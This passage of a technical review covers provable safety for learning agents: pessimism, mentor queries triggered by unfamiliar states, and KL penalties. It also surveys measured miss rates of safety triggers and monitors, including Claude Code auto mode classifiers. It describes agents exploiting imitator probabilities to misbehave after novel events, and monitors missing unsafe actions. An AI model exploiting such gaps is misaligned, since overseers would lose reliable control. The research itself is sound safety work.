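Kosoy shows that, when η is chosen to suit the discount factor, the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)<sup>1/4</sup>. Regret here means the shortfall from the best possible policy, a higher standard than the mentor's policy. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the upper bound on average regret halves and the upper bound on the number of requests doubles, so the mentor handles a much smaller share of the steps.

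The limit on regret also grows with *N*<sup>3/2</sup>. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor is about 31,600, and if the other constants are around 1, the result becomes informative only for an agent that plans about 10¹⁸ steps ahead. The result requires a finite number of states that the agent can observe directly, and the designer must fix the planning horizon in advance. Like Cohen and Hutter's theorem, it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

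Kosoy's agent can aim for the best possible policy because the mentor sometimes demonstrates the best action. Without that help, aiming for the best policy is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in general environments has to keep trying everything, and eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become impossible. This includes its own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore ask only that their agent match the mentor.

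### Why copying the mentor is not enough

It might seem simpler to train a model to predict what trusted people would do, and then keep the agent close to that model. Developers of language models do something similar. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they penalise it for departing from a base model that predicts human text. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the base policy *b*:

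$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

The penalty is large when the agent often takes actions that the base policy considers very unlikely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty becomes unreliable if the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of the trusted person. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator lacks the evidence to rule out some actions that the person would never take, so it has to give them some probability. If it gives 1% to rolling down a staircase, an agent can roll down 1% of staircases without penalty. An agent that rolls down every staircase incurs a penalty of only 6.6 bits each time.

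Their main theorem uses the same trick as the 2020 safety proof. For any model of the trusted person, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and pursues reward by any means afterwards. No training data from before the event can count against this program. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the weight of the original, and an agent that follows it incurs a total penalty of about 50 bits over its lifetime. Such a model makes the unprecedented event unattractive to the pessimistic agent, but in the imitator it allows the agent to misbehave once the event has occurred.

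More data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the history grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral-8x7B as the base model. The base model assigned non-negligible probability to simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the part of their argument about imitation, but it does not test their further claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

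Their remedy is to replace "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The base policy would be an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the trusted person would do, instead of guessing. The theory comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which presents the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that never resets and the first finite bounds on error for an agent acting in general environments. Cohen and Hutter's performance results lack such bounds. But this imitator is intractable too, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy.

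### Versions that a computer can run

Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues, advised by Cohen, built a working version at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. Their agent, described in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, replaces the world-models with a distribution over possible Q-values for each action. It decides using a low quantile of that distribution, a value that the true Q-value is unlikely to fall below. If the robot believes the value of crossing the rectangle is 0.9 with probability 90%, 0.7 with probability 7% and 0 with probability 3%, the 5% quantile is 0.7 and the 2% quantile is 0. These match the worst cases at β = 0.95 and β = 0.98.

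The team tested the agent in a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant receiving zero reward forever. Rewards and movements were partly random, and the mentor moved at random but safely. The agent never fell, outperformed the mentor and eventually stopped asking for help. This shows that the idea works when the agent can keep a separate record for every state and action. A neural network doesn't keep separate records, so learning about safe floors may raise its estimate for a similar-looking staircase. The team planned to apply the method to Cart-Pole, using a type of network to approximate the quantile, but the summary includes no results for it.

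In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary. This is a network trained to model the world so that the agent gets as little reward as possible, while still fitting the past data almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. Allowing the adversary a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic. Cohen argues that this approach addresses distribution shift, because the agent can try new actions inside the model and learn from the simulated punishment before it tries them in reality.

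The post reports no experiments, and the method would work only if the adversary found the relevant danger. In theory, the minimum covers every model in the set, including the one with the staircase. A trained adversary produces only what its training reaches, and a network that has seen only flat floors may have no way to represent a fall. The permitted difference in fit is also hard to set. If fit means total log probability, a model 10¹¹ times less probable than the best one is worse by about 25 nats. Over a million predictions, that averages 0.000025 nats each, which ordinary training noise could easily hide. A designer could allow a larger gap to be safe, but this would make the agent more timid.

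If the adversary can invent a plausible disaster for every action, the agent can't act at all. Cohen considers this a graceful failure, and suggests adding data that show which actions have turned out fine. He also proposes limiting pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and letting the agent take ordinary risks elsewhere. This would make the agent more useful, but the designer would have to know in advance which questions matter. The 2020 theorem was attractive because it didn't require a description of the catastrophe.

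## Guarantees from asking for help in unfamiliar states

A pessimistic agent needs a list of possible worlds that includes the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) removes this requirement. Its agent asks the mentor for help when its state is too far from any state in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. With this simpler trigger, Plaut and colleagues prove limits on both the agent's regret and the number of its requests, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved that requests become rare but not how soon. However, the proofs require assuming that experience carries over between similar states and that the agent can measure similarity.

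### The chance of getting through a whole run

Suppose an agent acts for *T* steps. At each step it observes a state *s* and either chooses an action *a* or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is therefore the product of the payoffs. For example, a run with payoffs of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 has about a 0.97 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

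Regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

where π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy. Low regret means little if the mentor is dangerous, since an agent can easily match a mentor who is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. In Plaut and colleagues' conference slides, regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two products. That version also penalises an agent whose chance of survival is a tenth of the mentor's when both chances are tiny.

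The agent never observes the payoffs. Its only feedback is the mentor's action when it asks for help. A robot that crosses a wet floor without slipping learns that it didn't slip, but not whether the risk was 1% or 0.001%. Because the payoffs don't influence what the agent does, one guarantee covers every danger that satisfies the assumptions, including a novel catastrophe.

Most theory of this kind requires only that the average regret per step go to zero as runs get longer. That is too weak when a single failure ends everything. Suppose the agent's extra risk at each step of a *T*-step run is 1/√*T*. The average goes to zero as *T* grows, but in a run of a million steps the agent takes an extra risk of 0.001 at every step and is almost certain to fail. If the extra risk were one in a billion per step, the total would be about 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret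 to go to zero as *T* grows. An agent set up for a longer run is then safer over that whole run, because the designer adjusts its caution to *T*, but the danger does not necessarily decrease during the run.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar state

The assumption that lets the agent transfer knowledge is called local generalization. It requires some constant *L* such that, for any two states *s* and *s′*,

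$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Both payoffs on the left are for acting in state *s*, one with the action the mentor would take in *s* and the other with the action the mentor would take in *s′*. If *L* is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, taking the mentor's *s′* action in *s* changes the chance of safety by at most 0.002.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the spots have a similar density and location, they probably carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one should be nearly as safe for the other. This assumption might fail if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm and the encoding recorded size as a single number. Plaut and colleagues answer that the spots would then not really be similar, and that a better encoding would reflect this.

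This answer preserves the assumption but makes the guarantees depend more on the encoding. Suppose an encoding places a doormat and a staircase 0.01 apart, and rolling forward is perfectly safe on the doormat and fatal on the staircase. The inequality then holds only if *L* is at least 100. The limits on regret are proportional to *L*, so a poor encoding can make them too loose to be useful even when the assumption holds.

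Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In one of Plaut and colleagues' examples, the states are random numbers between 0 and 1. The mentor takes one action inside a narrow hidden interval and another everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent that rarely asks for help will probably never ask inside the interval, so it can't work out where the interval is before its first mistake ends the run.

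### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's query rate goes to zero as *T* grows, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1, meaning the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if the states are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows *L* and every state in advance.

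The worst-case construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − *L*/(2*f*) in the middle, the steepest fall that local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right choice can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

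The number of sections determines how much damage this does. Suppose *T* is 1,000,000, *L* is 1 and the agent asks 100 times.

| Sections | Sections where the agent must guess | Average risk of a wrong action | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 400 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1 in 40,000 | About 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 1 in 4 million | About 88% |

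With 100 sections, the agent can ask once in each and never take a wrong action. With a million, it guesses almost everywhere, but the sections are so narrow that even a wrong action is nearly safe. With 10,000, the agent takes the wrong action on about 495,000 steps, and the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe. The proof uses the fact that if the number of requests grows more slowly than *T*, the number of sections can always be set between the number of requests and *T*.

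The mentor in this construction is very strange. With 10,000 sections, its policy consists of 10,000 unrelated choices, and longer runs require even more. By contrast, a doctor's choice of treatment doesn't flip at random with every hundredth of a degree in the patient's temperature. The theorem shows that an agent needs some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be, but not that ordinary tasks are hopeless.

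### Limiting the mentor's complexity

The positive results assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is limited by one of two standard measures.

The VC dimension of a class of policies with two actions is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "brake when an obstacle is closer than *c* metres" has a VC dimension of 1. Depending on *c*, a car may or may not brake for an obstacle at 2 metres, but no value of *c* makes it brake at 3 metres and not at 2.

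The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the opponent picks each state and reveals the right action after each guess. This dimension is infinite even for the braking rule, because the opponent can keep picking distances inside the range where *c* might still lie.

If only the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee also requires the states to be "smooth", meaning that at each step, no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution (ten times if σ is 0.1). This prevents an opponent from aiming at the exact point where the mentor's action changes.

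### The query rule

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a novelty trigger. The learner gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. A typical step goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a candidate policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and proposes that policy's action.
2. The agent searches the stored states in which the mentor took this same action and measures the distance to the nearest one.
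3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if there is no such state, the agent asks for help. It takes the mentor's action and stores the state and the action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

At random steps, the agent also asks for the mentor's action so that the learner can update its weights.

The learner compares its current state only with states where the mentor took the proposed action, because a nearby state where the mentor did something different doesn't show that the action is safe. Suppose a robot's state is its distance from the edge of a platform, and the threshold ε is 10 cm. The mentor has rolled forward at 2 metres from the edge and turned back at 1.7 metres. The robot is now at 1.75 metres, and the learner proposes to roll forward. The nearest stored state is only 5 cm away, so a trigger that ignored actions would not fire. But the nearest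 state where the mentor rolled forward is 25 cm away, so the robot asks for help.

### Few errors at a low price

A step counts as an error if the learner proposes something different from what the mentor would do. The learner makes a limited number of errors, and the trigger limits the loss each one can cause.

When the agent acts alone, step 2 has found a state within ε where the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, the agent's chance of safety is then at most *L*ε below the mentor's, even if the action is wrong. Plaut and colleagues also show that the difference between two products of payoffs is no larger than the sum of the step-by-step differences, provided that none of the agent's payoffs exceeds the mentor's. (They handle exceptions by counting such steps as ties.) Therefore

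$$R_T\le L\,\varepsilon\times(\text{number of errors})$$

Both a good learner and the trigger are needed. A good learner might make only a few errors, but without the trigger any of them could be fatal. The trigger would keep the harm from each error small, but a poor learner could make a million such errors, which could add up to a catastrophe.

The number of requests is also limited. Some are random, and some come from wrong proposals, which are rare. The rest come from states where the proposal was right but the agent had no similar example. Each of these requests adds a stored state more than ε away from every other state added this way with the same action. If the states have *n* dimensions and the largest distance between any two is *D*, only about (*D*/ε)<sup>*n*</sup> such states can fit for each action. A smaller ε makes errors less serious, but the agent has to ask more often before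 its examples cover the space.

### What the bounds promise

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2026), Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting

$$\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$$

and making random requests on a share *T*<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup> of the steps. For a class with VC dimension *d*, the limits are then of the order of

$$\text{regret: } L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

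$$\text{query rate: } T^{-1/(2n+2)}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

Here regret is the sum of the differences in payoff, and it also serves as a measure of total irreversible damage. For a class with finite Littlestone dimension, *d* is that dimension and the terms with σ disappear.

Both limits go to zero as *T* grows, but the speed depends heavily on *n*. The table shows the values for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

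| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Errors | Query rate | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 93% | 0.93 |

In one dimension, the agent asks for help about 32,000 times and makes about 32 errors, each of which adds at most 0.001 to the risk. In 100 dimensions, it asks on nearly every step, and the guarantee still provides almost no assurance. Reducing both the share of steps on which it asks and the bound on the risk to 1% would take 10⁸ steps in one dimension, 10⁴⁴ in ten and 10⁴⁰⁴ in a hundred. Even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions, so the method needs an encoding that reduces images to very few dimensions without losing the information that matters for safety.

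The ignored factors weaken the guarantees further. With *L*, *d* and σ all equal to 1, the expression in brackets in the regret limit is about 15 after a million steps, which raises the one-dimensional limit from 0.03 to 0.47. These are worst-case limits, and an agent that keeps to a few familiar routes might do much better. Plaut and colleagues attribute the poor rates to the number of requests needed to cover an *n*-dimensional space, and expect that examples collected before the run would help considerably.

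The settings can also favour safety over independence. A preprint of the 2025 paper has a regret factor of *T*<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup> and a query rate of *T*<sup>−1/(4n+2)</sup>. In one dimension (*n* = 1) and over a million steps (*T* = 1,000,000), these are 1% and 10%.

All these settings depend on *T*, which the designer may not know. Plaut and colleagues point to the standard remedy of running the algorithm in stages, each twice as long as the last. But an early, short stage would use a loose threshold, and running the agent for longer would not lower the limit on that stage's risk. The designer would still have to make the first stage long enough to be safe.

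### A case with explicit numbers

Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm for states described by a single number. Its limits contain no hidden constants, and it can learn the braking rule even if an opponent picks every state.

The algorithm divides the range into intervals of length 1/*g*. It asks the mentor what to do the first time it enters each interval, then repeats that answer whenever it returns. Once it has used an interval *T*/*g* times, it splits the interval in half and asks again if it enters a half with no answer. The mentor's action may differ between parts of an interval, so without another request the agent could repeat the same mistake for the rest of the run.

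Suppose the mentor's policy divides the range into at most *K* stretches with a single action each. The agent then makes at most (*D* + 4)*g* requests, and

$$R_T\le\frac{2LKT}{g^2}$$

Over a million steps with *L* = *D* = 1, *K* = 2 and *g* = 10,000, the agent asks for help on at most 5% of steps and its regret is at most 0.04. Doubling *g* raises the limit on requests to 10% and lowers the limit on regret to 0.01. A designer could use these numbers directly only for a task as simple as braking by distance.

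### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent can avoid catastrophe but still earn little reward. The 2025 paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets, while both its regret and its number of requests grow more slowly than *T*. Plaut and colleagues answer yes in the 2026 paper.

They compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

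$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, between 0 and 1, and the states marked *m* are those the mentor reaches. Suppose one action leads permanently to a state called Heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, and another leads permanently to Hell, with no reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1. Cohen and Hutter's performance result would not penalise the agent for any step after its mistake.

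The agent from the catastrophe problem needs no changes to meet this standard. The proof separates the loss of reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from taking worse actions in the states reached. A single error can cause a permanent loss of up to 1 at every remaining step, so the total can be about *T* times as large as the safety regret:

$$\text{Regret in reward}\le(T+1)\times\text{Safety regret}$$

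This is why the total safety regret has to go to zero. If it is 0.03, the agent loses at most about 3% of the reward available in the whole run. If it stayed constant, the average loss per step might never shrink. The final bound on reward regret is of order *T*<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, which gives the same percentages per step as the table above.

Local generalization must now hold for the environment's transitions. If the agent borrows an action from a similar state, the probability of any set of next states may differ from its probability under the mentor's action by at most *L* times the distance between the two states. The smoothness condition also applies to the environment. A deterministic environment meets this condition only if it has few possible states. Otherwise, the policy class must have a finite Littlestone dimension.

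"High reward" here means nearly as much as the mentor would earn. The agent never uses the rewards it receives, so it cannot discover that it could do better. Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor, but the proof requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

The guarantees depend on the distance in step 2. The theorems assume that the agent has a distance oracle, which gives the exact distance from the current state to the nearest relevant stored state, measured in an encoding where local generalization holds.

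Plaut and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it sounds. The agent only needs to be able to obtain this one distance. A suitable encoding must exist, but the agent doesn't have to know it or the value of *L*. They also argue that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a complete encoding of everything relevant to safety, and they note in the 2025 paper that many out-of-distribution detection methods already produce a score that could serve as the distance.

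But an existing score is useful only if a small value indicates that the mentor's answer carries over. A distance computed from the CoinRun agent's internal features, for example, could be close to zero even when the right action has changed. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues concede that their requirement is analogous to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which remains a major open problem.

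The proof depends on the detector measuring distances accurately. Suppose *L* is 1 and the detector reports a distance of 0.001 for a state that is 0.5 from the nearest example. If the agent takes a wrong action there, that one error can add 0.5 to the risk, about 16 times the total of 0.03 in the one-dimensional example. Overestimates are less dangerous because they only make the agent ask for help too often.

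Computation is another obstacle. The 2025 algorithm approximates the class of policies with a finite set of at most (41/δ)<sup>*d*</sup> candidates, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class and δ measures the precision of the approximation. For a million steps in one dimension, the recommended δ is 0.0001, so a class with a VC dimension of only 10 could require about 10⁵⁶ candidates, each with its own weight. Plaut and colleagues support their claims with proofs instead of experiments, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

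### Caution without a mentor

Later papers change where safety comes from. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to Bayesian guarantees. It proves that its agent's regret relative to the best available mentor grows more slowly than *T*, but leaves computable versions to future research. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor.

The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and at each step it can run this policy or abstain. Abstaining has a payoff of 0, while running the policy has a payoff of at most 1, with no lower bound. An input's distance from a central point measures how unfamiliar it is, and the payoff changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.

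Liaw and Plaut prove that if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an agent that always runs its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret, so this agent needs to be cautious. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero if every input is at distance *T*. Running the policy might then earn 1 every time or lose about *LT* at once, and the agent has no safe way to find out which.

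Between these extremes, their algorithm abstains whenever the distance is greater than about ln *T*, which is 13.8 for a million steps. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and runs the policy in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero, with a limit of the order of

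$$T^{-1/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}+P\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\big)$$

The probability on the right is the share of inputs outside the trusted region. If the constants are 1, the other term is about 1.9 for a million steps, even in one dimension. An agent that always abstained would have regret of at most 1 per step, so the limit is not useful for a run of this length. Liaw and Plaut include simulations but do not compare their algorithm with earlier cautious ones, because the assumptions differ too much for a fair test.

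This agent has to suffer losses to learn from them. The trusted region keeps each loss to roughly *L* ln *T*, which Liaw and Plaut regard as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any loss in their model, whereas no amount of later reward makes up for a person's death. The method also requires a safe way to do nothing. A delivery robot can stop at the top of the stairs, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to stop safely.

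## How often triggers miss, compared with what the theory promises

The theorems put an upper bound on the risk from agents that still need too much computation to run on realistic tasks. Few studies of the triggers that researchers have built report the closest equivalent to that bound, which is the share of dangerous steps at which the trigger fails to hand over to a human.

### What the studies measured

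Where a study gives no miss rate, the table shows the closest available measure.

| System | What counted as danger | Were the test dangers novel? | Miss rate or nearest measure | Query or false-alarm rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker, Pong | Paddle near the bottom of the screen | No | No catastrophes | None given | Saunders and colleagues |
| Blocker, Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Partly: an agent found new ways to die | 1 death per 10,000 frames | None given | Saunders and colleagues |
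| Ensembles and blockers, new grids | Entering lava | Known danger, new layouts | Share of grids that ended in lava | None given | Kenton and colleagues |
| Disagreement among heads | Falling into a hole | No | Reward only | Up to 700 steps of advice | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Variance of the return | Traps | No | Found 4, 4 and 1 of the 5 most uncertain states on three maps | Varied by threshold | Singi and colleagues |
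| ThriftyDAgger | Failing to thread a ring | No | No failures in 20 runs with help | Requests on about 2% of steps | Hoque and colleagues |
| Confidence triggers, CoinRun | Running past a moved coin | Yes | Less success than random asking | Varied, for example 5% of steps | Trinh and colleagues |
| Blocker, Island Navigation | Entering water | No | 0% on held-out data, but 22 entries in training | None given | Prakash and colleagues |
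| Robot failure detector | Mistakes that made the operator take over | No | 5% | 5% of frames | *ValueFormer* |
| Probe on a language model | High-risk tool calls | No | 29% and 31% for two models | None given | *Beyond the Black Box* |
| Claude Code auto mode | Actions beyond the user's wishes | Not tested separately | 17% of 52 | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | Changing items the user had not authorised | No, but deliberately hard | 81.0% | 19.8% | Ji and colleagues |
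| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks | Some were new to the developer | 12%, then 7% after changes | None given | Apollo Research |

Only the last six rows give the share of dangerous cases that a trigger missed. The studies of disagreement among heads, the variance of the return, ThriftyDAgger, AIM, pre-emptive deferral, PAINT, the moved coin and YRC-Bench did not measure misses. Researchers counted catastrophes in the Atari games and the lava grids, but that count also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

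No row in the table gives a miss rate for a novel catastrophe. Apollo Research's attacks come closest, but even those that were new to Anthropic were examples of a known danger. The moved coin was new to the agent, but Trinh and colleagues measured only how often the agent reached it.

The miss rates range from 0% to 81%, and most are not comparable. Anthropic measured 17% and Ji and colleagues measured 81% for the same product, but they tested it on very different cases.

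A miss rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. A trigger that fires at random on 20% of actions misses 80% of the dangerous ones. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance on those tasks. The robot detector did far better, but its two rates aren't directly comparable, because it had many frames to catch each mistake, while its false-alarm rate counts single frames.

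### What a clean record proves

Suppose a trigger faces *N* dangerous cases and catches them all. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The upper limit on *m*, with 95% confidence, is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

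The Pong blocker's training data contained 120 catastrophic examples. If these had been independent tests and the blocker had passed them all, they would have ruled out only miss rates above 2.5%. Ruling out miss rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a miss, or about 47,000 with one miss.

The labour formula from the Atari study gives the human time needed to find and label that many dangerous cases. The table uses the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, and their two values for ρ, the number of observations per catastrophic one. All times assume the human watches without breaks.

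| Highest miss rate still plausible | Clean tests needed | Time with an untrained agent (ρ = 166) | Time with a careful agent (ρ = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 4.4 hours | 110 days |
| 1% | 300 | 11 hours | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46 days | 76 years |

In Pong, a short program could do this labelling because the danger depends only on the height of the paddle. But a designer who can write such a program doesn't need to train a blocker.

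A long run without accidents can also contain few tests. Once the Pong agent had learned the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames. A million accident-free frames from that stage would test the blocker only about ten times, so a miss rate of up to 26% would still be plausible. The evidence for the Pong blocker is stronger than that, because the agent made many more attempts early in training and a hostile agent made others. Similar cases also count for less, so ten consecutive frames of a paddle sliding downwards are closer to one test than to ten.

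Even 30,000 independent tests only measure how often the trigger misses dangers from the tested distribution. Suppose it misses 1 in 10,000 of those and every danger from outside that distribution. If only 1% of dangers come from outside, it misses about 1% overall, about a hundred times the rate the tests seemed to establish.

Testing the agent where it will be used would include new dangers in their true proportion, but each miss would then be a real catastrophe. Rare kinds of danger could still be absent from the test. A kind that makes up 1 in 30,000 dangerous cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30,000 such cases.

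### Which changes detectors notice

Researchers can't collect examples of dangers that nobody has imagined, so they deliberately alter a familiar environment and check whether a detector flags the change. Early benchmarks mostly added independent noise at every step or changed a constant such as gravity. Many real faults persist over time, such as dust on a camera lens, which distorts every image in a similar way.

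Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested faults of this kind. They trained agents with random noise, then at a random moment in each test run made the noise correlated from step to step without making it stronger. The leading detector of the time, PEDM, uses an ensemble to predict the next state and treats a large prediction error as a sign of change. Its average AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself.

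Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector, DEXTER, that checks the last ten steps for statistical patterns. It had the best AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings with correlated noise. But another detector, PEDM, did better on some sudden, severe changes. When a strong outside force acted on the cart in Cart-Pole, PEDM raised the alarm after about one step, while DEXTER took 200 steps, about the length of an episode.

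These scores may also be too high. If a detector's AUROC fell below 0.5, Nasvytis and colleagues reported 1 minus the AUROC, which inflates the score of a reversed detector, just as swapping the labels did in the 2022 study of PPO.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine types of change in LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the change began a third of the way through. Some detectors' scores rise during a run even when nothing changes, so the researchers compared each altered step with the same step of an unaltered run. With this correction, one detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

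The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each type of change. The false-alarm column uses a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the altered steps. The delay is measured with the detector's own threshold, which the researchers set using normal runs. The maximum possible delay is 334.

| What changed | Best AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
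| Noise in the sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings shuffled over time | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all observations | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| All movements larger | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Movements gradually growing | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Observations arriving late | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
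| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Detectors caught broken sensors almost perfectly but often did poorly when the spacecraft responded differently to its controls. In the last row, the best detector, PEDM, has an average delay equal to the maximum, so its alarm never came in time to be useful in any of the 20 runs, a miss rate of 100%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still not raise an alarm. PEDM gave altered steps higher scores on average, but they rarely exceeded its threshold, which was the highest score from a set of normal runs.

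Ensemble disagreement, the basis of many triggers in the first table, did worse than PEDM on average. Its mean AUROC was 0.720, and when it caught 95% of altered steps, it also raised false alarms on 64% of normal ones. Ensembles came first in the 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, but it compared only three methods.

Small changes were harder to detect. When PEDM had to catch 95% of the altered steps, its false-alarm rate was 17.0% with movements 120% larger than normal and 69.5% with movements 15% larger. Some of these misses would do no harm, since an agent may cope with a small change. The benchmark measures whether detectors flag a change, dangerous or not. It also labels every step after the start of a change as altered, including steps on which the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. This makes the last row look somewhat worse than it should.

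The same researchers got better results in a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their new detector, ACTI, compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It had an average AUROC of 0.958 and raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps when it caught 95% of the altered ones. A simpler version that only predicts forwards did about as well, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead.

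Much of the improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which makes a detector more accurate but slower. The study kept only the four types of change that passed a severity check in every environment, so its averages are not comparable with those for the nine changes in LunarLander. At a false-alarm rate of 12.8%, a robot that takes ten steps a second would still raise more than one false alarm per second.

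### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To limit misses, the designer collects *N* dangerous cases and computes the trigger's score for each. The trigger then fires whenever a new score is at least as high as the *k*-th lowest of these. The guarantee requires the new dangerous case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the *N* + 1 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, and

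$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{N+1}$$

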